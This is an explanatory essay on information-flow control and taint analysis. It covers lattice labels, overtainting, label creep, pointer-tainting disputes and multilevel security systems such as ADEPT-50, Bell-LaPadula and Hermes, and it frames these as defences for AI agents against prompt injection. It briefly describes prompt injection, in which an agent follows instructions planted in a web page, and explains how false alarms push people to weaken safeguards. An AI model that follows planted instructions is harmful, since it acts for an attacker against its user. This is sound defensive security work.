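# How over-cautious labelling and alerting rules make AI safeguards unusable, and how to design around it

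## Labels, propagation rules and the price of caution

Information-flow control (IFC) is a family of computer security methods that label each piece of data, carry the label along as programs copy and combine the data, and check it before any action that could do harm. The label records how secret the data is (confidentiality) or how trustworthy it is (integrity). Researchers developed the basic theory in the 1970s, largely for military and government computers, where one machine might hold files at several levels of classification. In the 2020s the method returned as a defence for AI agents, which are language models that can send email, edit files or run code. An agent that reads a hostile web page may follow instructions an attacker has planted there, an attack called prompt injection.

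Ordinary file permissions do not solve this kind of problem. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that a permission controls who may open a file but does not limit what the program then does with the contents. To prevent leaks, an administrator would have to grant access only to programs that will never leak, and the permission system cannot identify those programs.

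Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes for coding and office agents, divides the method into three steps. First, the software labels data at a source, where it enters the system. A propagation rule then determines the label of every result from the labels of its inputs. Finally, a policy engine checks the labels at a sink, which is an action such as sending an email, and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. In Microsoft's example, a user named Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures that only Alex and Priya may read. Another is from Marco, who wants to know the figures. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes is labelled "readable by Alex only", because only Alex may read both. The check therefore stops the agent from replying to Marco on its own.

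A taint is a label for data that came from, or was influenced by, a source of concern. In most discussions of AI agents, the taint is "untrusted".

### Ordering labels and joining them

The check at the sink needs a way to compare labels, and the propagation rule needs a way to combine them. Denning (1976) supplied both in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her model has a set of security classes (the labels) and a flow relation, written A → B when information in class A may move into class B. She argued that the relation has to be an ordering for the policy to make sense. Copying a variable onto itself is harmless, so A → A. If data may go from A to B and from B to C, then it may go from A to C, because otherwise anyone could get around the ban by copying through B. And if information may flow both ways between two classes, one of them is redundant.

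The label of a combined result is the join (⊔) of the input labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Denning argues that if a policy allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, anyone could get round the ban by running the first statement with b set to zero. The result's class must therefore be one into which each input could have flowed separately. It need not be any higher, so the rule picks the least restrictive one. With a few further assumptions (a finite set of classes, and a lowest one), the classes form a lattice.

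Two labels are enough to show how this works for secrecy. Public data may go anywhere, while secret data may go only to places cleared for secrets, so "secret" is the more restrictive label:

public ⊔ public = public  
public ⊔ secret = secret  
secret ⊔ secret = secret

Data is labelled either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that combines the two is untrusted (trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted). An email that an assistant drafts from its user's instructions and a stranger's web page is therefore labelled untrusted.

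Secrecy and trust restrict the flow of data in opposite directions, an observation Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Biba. Confidentiality keeps information away from the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps out information from the wrong sources. Data may therefore move somewhere more secret or less trusted, but not somewhere less secret or more trusted. A public notice may go into a secret dossier, for example, but an unchecked download may not go into a verified configuration file. Combined data has the highest secrecy and the lowest trust of any of its sources.

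Two notations for combining labels are in use. *SPA* (2026), a design for AI agents that keep data between queries, takes the join of the secrecy parts and the meet (greatest lower bound) of the trust parts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks "untrusted" above "trusted", so that higher means more restricted for both kinds of label and a single join combines both. The same operation covers lists of permitted readers, where a shorter list is more restrictive. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

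### The conservative merge

The default propagation rule in this literature, here called the conservative merge, is one line long. Whenever a step computes z from x and y,

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

and likewise for any number of inputs. The join itself is not where the caution lies, since it is by definition the least restrictive label that would do if both inputs mattered. The caution lies in assuming that both inputs did matter. Denning made the combining operator independent of the function that combines the values, so adding two numbers, comparing them and throwing one of them away all produce the same label. Kolluri and colleagues call the rule a "conservative over-approximation".

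Designers accept this for good reasons. The rule misses no flow that it models, because the join over all the inputs is restrictive enough even if z depends on only some of them. It also takes little computation. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a compiler that checks programs before they run and needs only one running label per expression, rather than a separate comparison for each input.

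The third reason is that nobody can build the exact alternative. Denning and Denning asked whether a procedure could decide, for any program, if some run of it would move information from x to y against the policy. Applied to the statement "if f(x) halts then y := 0", such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They therefore settled for asking whether the program text specifies a flow, whether or not the flow can ever occur, and they gave an example of what that loses:

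if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z

This program never copies z into y, because x cannot be both zero and non-zero. The compiler still rejects the program if the policy forbids a flow from z to y.

The qualification "that it models" matters because information can also travel through a program's choices. After "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who knows that b was not zero beforehand can tell from b whether a was zero. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and a system that updates labels only when an assignment runs can miss it. She reproduces a program by Fenton in which a is secret, while b and c both start out false and public. If a is false, the program sets c to true; then, if c is false, it sets b to true. When a is true, the first assignment never runs, so c is still labelled public when the program tests it, and b becomes true without losing its public label. When a is false, c becomes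 true and secret, and the second assignment never runs. In both cases b ends up equal to a, with a public label. Denning's remedy was to have the compiler insert label updates for the branch not taken. Her model does not cover running time, power consumption or other side effects of computation.

### Noninterference, and a program that fails the check anyway

These rules are meant to guarantee noninterference, which means that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs or, for trust, that untrusted inputs cannot affect protected outputs. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) defines it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with a second if removing the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves the second group's output unchanged. Sabelfeld and Myers define it for programs. If a program runs twice with the same public inputs but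 different secret ones, an observer of the public outputs must not be able to tell the runs apart. The corresponding test for an AI agent under a trust policy would be to vary the text of a web page and check whether the agent's consequential actions changed.

The definition concerns what a program does, whereas labels record how it was put together, and the two can disagree. Consider three lines, with the label of each result on the right:

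```
x := read(salary)         secret
y := read(room_number)    public
z := y + 0 * x            public ⊔ secret = secret
```

Suppose the room number is 12. Then z is 12 whether the salary is 50,000, 90,000 or any other amount. Because the salary doesn't affect z, the program passes the noninterference test and anyone could safely publish z. The conservative merge still labels z secret, so a check on outgoing email would block it.

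A more sophisticated compiler could spot the multiplication by zero. But if the zero were replaced by a long calculation that always happens to return zero, the compiler would have to prove that it does before dropping the label. In practice, the unused input is seldom a number multiplied by zero and more often a file that a program opened but did not need. Denning and Denning list four early systems, including the military time-sharing system ADEPT-50, that required every input to be allowed to flow into every output, even when an output depended on only some of the inputs. Such systems were easy to build because they ignored the structure of the program. The problem is harder with language models because there is no program text to analyse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that for now one can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its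 input.

Overtainting is marking data that the source did not influence, and undertainting is failing to mark data that it did influence. The salary program is an example of overtainting, and Fenton's program is an example of undertainting. Finding out how often overtainting happens in real software requires measurement.

### Why labels only rise

The other problem is that restrictions build up over time. A join is never less restrictive than any of its inputs, so a label can only stay the same or rise along a chain of computations. Some systems make this worse by never lowering an object's label, even when new contents replace the old. Under such a rule, a variable that once held a secret stays labelled secret after the program overwrites it with a constant, although copying it would reveal nothing.

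There is some reason for caution even in this case. Sabelfeld and Myers note that if two threads run side by side, the second may put a secret back into the variable just before the first copies it. Similarly, they explain that a whole process is kept at a high label once it has branched on a secret because a system that tracks only the current run has no record of what the other branch would have done. Lowering the label could therefore cause a leak like the one in Fenton's program. The result is label creep, in which labels in a running system rise steadily until most data and actions are restricted. Sabelfeld and Myers judged that it made run-time labelling "too restrictive to be generally useful". Military systems had this problem decades ago. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used an abstract simulation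 of AI agents and found that rearranging the agents reduced the spread of labels but could not fully prevent it.

Someone has to decide that it is safe to relax a label, or write a rule for when it is. This applies both to declassification, which lowers a secrecy label, and to endorsement, which raises a trust label.

### Counting the errors

A check can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the check flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of all harmful cases that it misses. Suppose an office sends 1,000 harmless emails and 10 that leak secrets, and a check stops all 10 leaks along with 300 of the harmless messages. Its false-negative rate is zero and its false-positive rate is 30%. (Neither figure is the share of alerts that are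 false, which here is 300 out of 310.)

Operators can tune many detectors either to miss less or to raise fewer false positives. The US standards institute NIST (2003) described this tradeoff in intrusion detection systems. The conservative merge is at one extreme. It misses nothing in the flows it models, provided the labels at the source are correct, but it does not limit false positives.

Not all of those false positives come from overtainting. In Microsoft's example, a reply to Marco that only proposed a time for lunch would carry the same "Alex only" label as one that quoted the sales figures, and that label would be wrong. But if Alex has decided that Marco may have the figures, the reply that quotes them is correctly labelled, since it does contain restricted data, and blocking it is still unwanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions ordinary cases like this, such as an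 agent that has to follow external documentation or release selected sensitive information. Better tracking of which inputs mattered would let the lunch reply through, but somebody would still have to lower the label on the sales figures before they could be sent.

### From spreading marks to weaker protection

Restrictive labels spread because each join keeps the most restrictive label among its inputs. As data is mixed in ordinary work, checks at the sinks then fire on harmless actions. The people who have to clear those checks may stop heeding them, or use workarounds that avoid, weaken or switch off the control. Microsoft says routine human approval of agents' actions "scales poorly, erodes vigilance". Whether people react in these ways is an empirical question, but if they do, protection falls even though the rule has missed nothing. The share of harmful actions stopped is roughly the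 share that still passes through the control, times the share of those that the control flags, times the share of flags that a person acts on. As an invented example, suppose a rule flags every harmful action, but a fifth of the work has moved outside the control and reviewers approve half of the flagged actions. The rule stops 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 40%, of harmful actions. A laxer rule that flags 90%, that nobody avoids and whose alerts people heed nine times out of ten, stops 1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

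## How taint spreads too far in program analysis

Taint analysis applies information-flow labels to ordinary software, usually with two values, tainted and untainted. Security engineers use it to catch attacks that use network input to take control of a program, and to find apps that leak private data. A dynamic analysis tracks the labels while the program runs, whereas a static analysis infers them from the code alone. The designer of either kind must decide which operations pass a label on, and most choices either overtaint, labelling too much data, or undertaint, labelling too little.

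Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis and Forward Symbolic Execution*, wrote the common choices as formal rules for a small programming language. Every value becomes a pair ⟨v, t⟩, where v is the ordinary value and t is T (tainted) or F (untainted). A taint policy states which inputs start tainted, how each operation computes the t of its result, and which operations may not use tainted values. Their main example policy defends against attackers who hijack a program by changing the address it jumps to. All user input starts tainted, and the program halts if it is about to jump to a tainted address.

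### Copying and arithmetic

Constants are untainted, and a copy has the same taint as the original. An operation on two values with taints t₁ and t₂ gives a result with taint t₁ ∨ t₂, so the result is tainted if either value is. This is the conservative merge with two labels, tainted and untainted.

```
x := 2 * get_input()     tainted
y := 5 + x               tainted
goto y                   halt
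```

If the user enters 20, y is 45 and the program halts instead of jumping to address 45. This is correct because the address came from the user's input.

The rule misses no flow through arithmetic, but it overtaints when the operands cancel out. The result of "a xor a" is zero for every a, and programs for x86 processors often use it to clear a register. The basic rule still marks the result whenever a is tainted. Some analysis tools recognise this idiom and remove the mark, which is safe because the result is always zero.

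Other exceptions are less safe. The output of a cryptographic hash function depends on its input, but an attacker cannot feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Schwartz and colleagues note that some applications can therefore treat hashes as untainted. This makes sense for the jump check, where the danger is that an attacker chooses the address. It would be a mistake in a secrecy policy, because anyone who sees the plain hash of a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possible PINs and find the match.

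Label creep also affects taint, and Schwartz and colleagues call it taint spread. The basic policy never removes taint from a value computed from tainted data, though overwriting a variable with a constant clears its taint.

### Table lookups and pointers

When a program reads from memory, the value stored there may be tainted, and so may the address that the program used to find it.

```
x := get_input()
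y := load(table + x)
goto y
```

If y's taint depends only on the taint of the stored value, y is untainted, because the table belongs to the program. But the user can choose an x that reaches any cell in memory, so an attacker can make the program jump to any untainted value stored there. This policy therefore undertaints y. The alternative, pointer tainting, taints y if either the stored value or the address is tainted.

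Pointer tainting catches this attack, but it also stops legitimate programs that work the same way. The network tool tcpdump uses the first byte of a packet as an index into a table of functions, then calls the function that prints that type of packet. According to Schwartz and colleagues, pointer tainting would raise an error on every non-trivial run of tcpdump.

The mark in tcpdump is arguably correct, since the packet does determine which function runs. The alarm is false because all the functions in the table are safe to call, and a taint mark does not record that. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) gives an example of overtainting in the strict sense, using a table with the same item at every position. As long as the index stays within the table, it has no effect on the value read. A more exact propagation rule could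 avoid marking that value, but tcpdump needs a better check at the sink.

*Real-World Buffer Overflow Protection for Userspace & Kernelspace* (Dalton, Kannan and Kozyrakis, 2008) introduced a better check for buffer overflow attacks. Most earlier detectors stopped a program if it used a tainted address without first checking that it was within bounds. This caused false alarms in common functions such as tolower, which converts a letter to lower case by looking up a byte in a table of 256 entries. The lookup needs no bounds check because a byte has only 256 possible values. The false alarms appeared when people compiled files with gcc or compressed data with gzip.

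The same detectors also missed attacks, because they mistook certain comparisons for bounds checks and cleared the taint. The library function strtok compares each input character with a set of allowed characters, so its output was always marked untainted, and detectors could miss an attack on the atphttpd web server.

The replacement gives each memory location two marks, one for untrusted data and one for legitimate pointers. Adding an index to a legitimate pointer produces another legitimate pointer, so tolower passes. The system raises an alarm only when the program follows an address that is tainted and lacks the pointer mark. Dalton and colleagues ran this on a modified SPARC processor under Linux and found no false positives in real applications such as GCC and Apache, or in the Linux kernel. However, the guarantee is narrower, because the check catches an attacker who supplies a complete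 address but misses an oversized index added to a legitimate pointer, as in the three-line program above. The sum has the pointer mark, so the system raises no alarm.

### The dispute over pointer tainting

Pointer tainting spreads furthest when the values it marks are themselves pointers:

```
p := load(table + x)     tainted, because x is
q := load(p + 8)         tainted, because p is
r := load(q)             tainted, because q is
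```

The user influenced only the choice of p, but everything the program reads through p now carries the mark. Operating systems link many of their internal records with pointers, so a mark that enters those records can reach unrelated programs' data and, in the worst case, spread through the whole machine.

Slowinska and Bos argued that pointer tainting has serious, inherent problems with both false positives and false negatives. Dalton, Kannan and Kozyrakis replied in *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) that the critics had confused two uses of the technique, and that many of their objections applied to analysing malware but not to protecting memory from corruption. Slowinska and Bos responded in September 2010 with *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless (But We All See the Point of Tainting)*.

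The distinction between using pointer tainting to detect memory corruption and using it to follow information seems sound. To detect a keylogger, which secretly records what someone types, an analyst can taint the keystrokes and see where they go. Keyboard software commonly uses a table to turn key codes into characters. The taint is lost at that lookup unless the analyst uses pointer tainting, which then spreads the taint along every pointer it touches. A detector for memory corruption can avoid this dilemma because it only has to recognise forged addresses. The results with GCC and Apache are good evidence that one such detector works, but little evidence that pointer tainting works as a general way to follow information.

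### Branches

Branches give rise to implicit flows, as in Fenton's program.

```
x := get_input()
if x = 1 then y := 1
z := 42
```

The input x determines whether y becomes 1, while z is 42 either way. An analysis that follows only data flow undertaints y, and a purely dynamic analysis cannot correct this because, in a run where x is 1, both assignments happen and nothing shows that only the assignment to y depended on x.

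The usual remedy is to examine the program text to find the first point that every path from the branch to the end of the procedure must pass through. Compiler researchers call this point the immediate post-dominator. Every assignment between the branch and that point receives the condition's taint. In the example, y becomes tainted and z does not.

This rule overtaints because it ignores the values assigned. After "if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 1", the variable l is 1 whatever h was, but the analysis marks it anyway. Overtainting can be extreme in larger programs. Hough and Bell cite Penumbra, Clause and Orso's debugging tool for finding the inputs responsible for a program failure. When it followed branches, it marked nearly all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. Attariyan and Flinn's tool for diagnosing configuration errors identified almost every configuration value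 as a cause.

In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues measured how many warnings about branches were false. They ran JLift, a static tool that checks Java code for noninterference, on three login methods from the SSH library J2SSH and on the RSA, MD5 and DES routines from the cryptography library Bouncy Castle. They labelled passwords, keys and similar data as secret, then checked by hand whether the program path behind each alarm could occur.

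JLift raised 887 alarms. Seventeen were for explicit flows, in which the program passes secret data directly to an output, and all of these were genuine. The other 870 were for implicit flows, and 725 of them (83%) were false. The share of false alarms ranged from 3 of 7 for password login to 199 of 209 for MD5.

Most of the false alarms came from exceptions, the errors that interrupt a Java program. If an exception stops the program after a branch on secret data, an observer may be able to tell which way the branch went. Almost any line of Java can in principle throw an exception, so JLift has to warn about each line where it cannot rule one out. In one J2SSH routine, for example, it warned that the program might try to create an array of negative size, but the size came from the length of another array and could never be negative. Of the 757 alarms about unchecked exceptions such as this,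 706 (93%) were false, compared with 14 of the 46 alarms about ordinary branches (30%).

These figures may overstate the problem slightly, because King and colleagues counted an alarm as false unless they could confirm that the path was possible. But they also chose code that constantly handles secrets, where real leaks should be unusually common.

Ignoring implicit flows would have removed every false alarm in the study, but also 145 of the 162 genuine ones. Not all of those leaks were serious. Some revealed that a username was valid, but only after the user had entered the correct password. Someone still has to look at an alarm to tell whether the leak is serious.

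Programmers who had to satisfy such a checker took a shortcut by writing empty exception handlers, which catch an error and do nothing. King and colleagues found 568 of them in Civitas, a voting system with over 13,000 lines of code in Jif, the language on which JLift is based. In 429 of these handlers, the programmers had named the error "imposs", for impossible. They were probably right in most cases, but wherever they were wrong, the handler had silenced a valid warning.

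### Tainting fewer branches

Several researchers have tried following some branches but not all. *DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) selects the branches that seem to matter most. According to Hough and Bell, it uses symbolic execution to work out the conditions an input must meet for the program to follow a given path, then spreads taint along that path only when exactly one input value can lead there. For example, if a program writes a space only when it reads a plus sign, anyone who sees the space can tell that the input was a plus sign.

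The method does not spread taint along paths that many inputs can reach. After "if salary > 50,000 then y := 1", y reveals something about the salary but would stay untainted. One such comparison leaks little, but King and colleagues point out that an attacker who can repeat it with different thresholds may eventually recover the entire secret.

DTA++ can also overtaint after the branches it selects. Hough and Bell show this with a short routine that copies text, replacing each plus sign with a space, and throws an exception if the text already contains a space. They give each input character its own taint and run the routine on "Hello+World". The plus sign should taint only the space that replaces it. But because the routine might throw an exception, its paths do not all meet again until its end. The standard rule therefore keeps the plus sign's taint active until then, and the taint spreads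 to every letter of "World".

Hough and Bell's system, Conflux, follows only branches that test whether two values are equal. It also narrows each branch's scope to what they call a binding scope, the statements that can run only if the program took that branch. In the text-copying routine, these rules leave only the assignment that writes the space.

Loops need a further rule. The following fragment, simplified from one of Hough and Bell's examples, checks whether a list contains the letter h:

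```
x := -1
for each character c in the list:
    if c = 'h' then x := 0
```

The condition tests a new character on each pass through the loop, but the assignment always writes the same value to the same place. Any of several characters could have triggered the assignment, so Conflux treats its link to each one as weak and adds no taint. If the program stored the position of the h instead of zero, the assigned value would change between passes, and Conflux would taint x.

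Hough and Bell tested Conflux on a benchmark of popular Java programs against several existing policies, one of them a leading method for reducing overtainting. Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision P (the share of reported taints that are correct) and recall R (the share of expected taints that the tool reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Conflux had the highest F1 score on 43 of 48 tests. That is a strong result for overall accuracy, but a policy can have a higher F1 score and still miss more taints. For example, a hypothetical policy with 50% precision that misses nothing scores 0.67, while one with 90% precision that misses a fifth of the expected taints scores 0.85.

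The answer also depends on which taints count as correct. Hough and Bell call a value overtainted if the mark conveys a relationship that is not useful for the application. Noninterference is stricter and counts any influence. In the fragment above, if the list has exactly one h, changing that letter changes x from 0 to −1, so anyone who reads x learns whether the list contains an h. Leaving x untainted may improve a debugging tool, where the user wants a short list of likely causes, but it is a false negative in a system meant to prevent leaks.

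### Taint explosion in static tools

Static tools also overtaint because they must work out, without running the program, which objects each pointer may refer to. These objects form the pointer's points-to set. When a program writes tainted data through a pointer, the tool taints everything in the set. If the set is too large, the false taint spreads to whatever uses those objects, until most of the program's data is tainted. *Hybrid Pruning* (Das, Bose and colleagues, 2022) calls this taint explosion.

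In one example, a function takes two buffers and returns a pointer to one of them, and the program calls it twice with a different pair each time. The static analysis doesn't distinguish between the two calls, so it treats the returned pointer as if it could point to any of the four buffers. When the program reads user data into a buffer through that pointer, the analysis marks all four as tainted, although only one receives the data. The tool then reports five possible out-of-bounds writes, two of which are real bugs.

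Hybrid pruning runs the program on test inputs, records what each pointer actually pointed to, and removes the other possibilities from the points-to sets. Its opportunistic mode uses the recorded facts for code that ran and falls back on static analysis for code that did not. In the example, this mode reports exactly the two real bugs. Its other mode, propagation-only, starts from only the recorded facts and misses one of the bugs because the tests never reached the code containing it.

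The same tradeoff appeared in a larger evaluation of 12 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge (a hacking contest for automated systems) and 8 real-world applications. On the contest programs, the opportunistic mode cut warnings by up to 36% and the propagation-only mode by up to 56%. Across all 20 programs, the opportunistic mode detected 19 of 20 bugs and the propagation-only mode detected 15. Even the opportunistic mode can miss bugs in code that the tests ran, since the same pointer might refer to a different location on another input. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsound in principle.

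### Removing only impossible flows

A fix for over-tainting avoids new missed flows if it removes a taint mark only after establishing that the flow cannot happen. The exception for "a xor a", which is always zero, is a small example. *Field-Sensitive Over-Tainting Reduction in IFDS Taint Analysis via CFL-Reachability* (Gui, Tao and Xue, 2026) applies the same principle to FlowDroid, a static analysis tool that looks for data leaks in Android apps.

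FlowDroid records the location of tainted data as a chain of fields, such as this.a.w.c. To keep the analysis finite, it cuts long chains to a set length. With a limit of two fields, this.a.w.c becomes this.a.w, and everything inside w counts as tainted. In code from a music app, private data went into field c and the app logged field f of the same object, so FlowDroid reported a leak that did not exist. Raising the limit to three would remove this false alarm, but FlowDroid would still cut longer chains elsewhere.

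The new tool, TnFix, first builds a graph of the field chains that can occur in the program. It then discards any tainted chain that does not fit the graph. This should add no misses if the graph includes every real flow, so Gui and colleagues added flows from taint sources and library code. On 29 apps that both TnFix and FlowDroid could analyse, TnFix reduced false positives by an average of 12.2% and ran 2.5 times as fast. It also finished analysing 7 apps that FlowDroid could not complete within three hours.

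TnFix is therefore the best candidate for removing false positives without adding misses, although it left most of FlowDroid's false positives in place. Hybrid pruning achieved larger reductions by relying on a limited set of test runs. DTA++ and Conflux ignore some real influences by design, but Gui and colleagues report that both still overtaint.

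## How labels rise in multilevel security systems

Taint marks in program analysis usually last only as long as the analysis, but multilevel security systems attach labels to files and messages, so an unnecessary restriction can remain after the session that caused it ends. These systems let people with different clearances share a computer that holds information at several classification levels. In the United States, the levels are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A label may also name compartments, or restricted subject areas, such as NUCLEAR. A reader needs clearance for the level and for every compartment on the label.

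### The high-water mark

ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s, was one of the first to enforce these rules in software. Its designers had to decide how to label a new file made from existing ones. *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes the dispute over this decision, in which operations staff feared too many over-classified files and security officers feared too many under-classified ones.

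When someone logged in, ADEPT-50 gave the session the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels, and only the compartments they had in common. This was the ceiling on what the session could open. The system also kept a running label, which started at the bottom and changed each time the session opened a file:

new level = the higher of the old level and the file's level  
new compartments = the old compartments plus the file's compartments

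Any file the session created took this running label. Weissman called it the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how full a bath has been. It is the conservative merge applied to a whole working session. An invented afternoon shows the effect:

| Action | High-water mark afterwards |
|---|---|
| Open a room list (Unclassified) | Unclassified |
| Open a convoy plan (Secret, NATO) | Secret, NATO |
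| Open a cipher budget (Confidential, CRYPTO) | Secret, NATO, CRYPTO |
| Create a lunch menu | Secret, NATO, CRYPTO |

Only people cleared for both compartments can now read the menu, although none of the files the user opened needed both. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "tends to overclassify" files created late in a session. Users could lower a session's clearance with the RECLASS command, but never below the current high-water mark.

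ADEPT-50 did not change the labels of existing files. Labels rise faster if a system also raises the label of any file that a session writes to. Suppose everyone in an office shares an Unclassified spelling dictionary, and the spelling program saves new words to it. If someone checks a word with a Confidential report open and the program updates the dictionary, the dictionary becomes Confidential. Colleagues without a clearance can no longer use it. If someone then does the same with a Secret file open, the dictionary becomes Secret. Anyone who can still open it has their session raised to Secret, even if they only want to check an unclassified document. The rule is there because one of the saved words might be a secret codename, but the system can't recognise the far more common case in which none of them is.

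ADEPT-50 avoided this problem by not relabelling existing files, but this allowed leaks. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, pointed out that a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something its user did not ask for, could copy classified data into an existing unclassified file. He also predicted, without measuring it, that routine overclassification of new files would lead people to downgrade files routinely, making mistakes or deliberate violations harder to spot among the legitimate changes. Landwehr reported that ADEPT-50, which ran at several Pentagon sites, had an acceptable interface, but he based this partly on conversations with Weissman and another employee of the company that built it.

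### No read up, no write down

David Bell and Len LaPadula, working at the research organisation MITRE in the early 1970s, produced the model that most later military systems followed. It closes the gap that ADEPT-50 left open. Let L(s) be the current label of a running program s, and L(o) the label of a file o. Then

s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o)  
s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s)

where ≥ means at least as high a level and at least the same compartments. These are the rules of no read up and no write down.

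Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) uses an example to explain why the second rule is needed. An attacker hides a macro, a small program, in a Confidential file and asks a colleague with a Top Secret clearance to look at it. The macro is written to copy the colleague's Top Secret files into a Confidential file that the attacker can read. If the colleague's word processor is running at Top Secret, the macro can read those files but cannot write to the Confidential one, and if it is running at Confidential, the macro can write there but cannot read anything higher. The files are protected in both cases even if the colleague doesn't notice the macro.

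The same rules also block legitimate work. If the colleague removes every sensitive sentence from a Top Secret report, they still cannot save the result as Confidential, because the system blocks a Top Secret program from writing to a lower file regardless of what the text contains.

Bell and LaPadula also adopted a tranquility principle, under which no operation may change the label of a file in use. This keeps labels from rising, but users must choose a level before they start. An officer working at Secret who wants to update an Unclassified calendar has to begin a separate session. The alternative is to let a program's label float, so that it starts low and rises when the program reads something higher. The officer can then open a Secret file without planning ahead, but can no longer update the calendar after doing so.

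Floating labels can also stop a program from writing to its own files partway through a task. A program that has read Secret CRYPTO files might keep working notes in a temporary file with the same label. If it then reads a Secret NUCLEAR file, its own label becomes Secret CRYPTO NUCLEAR, and it can no longer write to the temporary file. Developers had to rewrite or modify many applications to handle this. Compartments could also accumulate on a label until no one was cleared for all of them.

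Lists of permitted readers have the same problem, because each join can only shorten them. Landwehr writes that Hinke and Schaefer encountered this while designing a secure database for the Air Force. They recommended against applying the rule to such lists, since users would tend to end up writing data that only they could read.

### When programs lose trust

Biba turned the model round for trust labels. Under his strict policy, a program may not read anything less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted. His low-water-mark policy lets the program read the less trusted file but lowers the program's own label to match:

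new trust of program = the lower of its old trust and the file's trust

An installer might start with high trust, open a system configuration file and write half of the new settings. It then reads a downloaded text file to find the user's preferred language. Reading the download lowers the installer's trust, so the system refuses the remaining writes and leaves the configuration file half finished. Designers call this self-revocation, because the program's own action took away its rights. The refusal is justified if the download could have influenced the remaining settings, but the rule applies even if the program ignores what it read.

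LOMAC, a security module for the Linux kernel that Timothy Fraser presented in 2000, put the low-water mark into an ordinary operating system. It demoted processes that read low-trust data, such as data from the network, and stopped them from altering high-trust files. An attacker who took over a network program would therefore not gain the power to alter the system. The same rule would also stop a legitimate program that needed to read from the network and change high-trust files, unless someone made an exception for it.

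Since Vista, Windows has assigned integrity levels to files and processes. By default, a process cannot write to anything above its own level, but it can read files below its level without being demoted. This avoids self-revocation and many requests for user confirmation. It also gives up part of Biba's guarantee, since a malicious download can still influence a more trusted program that opens it.

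### Programs exempt from the rules

Bell and LaPadula recognised that their write rule was stricter than military practice, so they allowed for "trusted subjects" (later usually called trusted processes), programs that could break the rule because someone had established that they would not misuse the exemption. Landwehr thought the model's main problems were the safe operations it prohibited. Builders could either follow the model and lose important functions, or keep those functions by relying heavily on trusted processes. The model gave them little guidance on which processes to trust.

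In the mid-1970s the US Navy and the defence research agency DARPA ran the Military Message Experiment, for which three teams designed email systems for the headquarters of the Commander-in-Chief Pacific. Miller (1979), in *HERMES Security Design*, recounts that everyone involved came to agree that a usable system could not enforce security rules rigidly. For example, a user answering a Secret message with an Unclassified one might want to copy the subject line. Under strict rules the user would have to retype it, because copying would move text from Secret to Unclassified.

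The teams solved this with a "Trusted Job", the only part of each system that could break the write rule. It had to show the user exactly what it was about to downgrade and wait for approval. On a display terminal, the user had to confirm every screenful separately.

In Hermes, a system built by the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, users had to approve downgrades in unexpected places. For example, a user could ask for a list of all messages with "Roses" in the subject line. The search had to run at the user's highest level because some subject lines might be classified, but Hermes treated the resulting list as Unclassified. The user therefore had to approve downgrading a few message numbers.

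Military and civilian volunteers who tried the first version in 1977 found the confirmations too frequent and very annoying. Most commands started at the user's highest level, so Hermes had to downgrade them before it could carry them out. The volunteers also found it confusing to be "at a security level" while drafting, and expected the computer to choose the right level for them. Miller does not say how many people took part or whether they approved any downgrades by mistake. The trial is good evidence that the prompts irritated people, but it did not measure how well the prompts worked as a check.

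The redesign later that year gave each message a single level, switched levels automatically and rarely required confirmation. But if one paragraph of a single-level message is Secret, the harmless paragraphs must be labelled Secret too.

Landwehr suggested in 1981 that designers could write security models for particular applications instead of adding exemptions to a general one. He did this for message systems with Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean in *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (1984). They argued that once a system depends on trusted processes, the Bell-LaPadula rules no longer describe what it enforces, and users and evaluators cannot work out the real policy from them. Their model made downgrading part of the policy. Only a user with the role of downgrader could lower a classification, and only by invoking an operation for that purpose. A message could also contain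 parts with different labels, so an Unclassified paragraph could stay Unclassified inside a Secret message. (The decentralized label model, from programming-language research, later built permission to relax a label into the label itself.)

### System Z

McLean also showed why the rules for changing labels matter as much as the rules for reading and writing. Bell and LaPadula had proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every operation preserves the two access rules, the system stays secure. McLean's counterexample, System Z, meets the theorem's conditions but does not protect any data.

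In its simplest form, System Z has one operation. Whenever anyone asks for access to a file, the system lowers every user, program and file to the lowest level and then grants the request. Since everything is now at the same level, nobody is reading up or writing down. Each state satisfies both rules, even when an uncleared user has just opened a Top Secret file.

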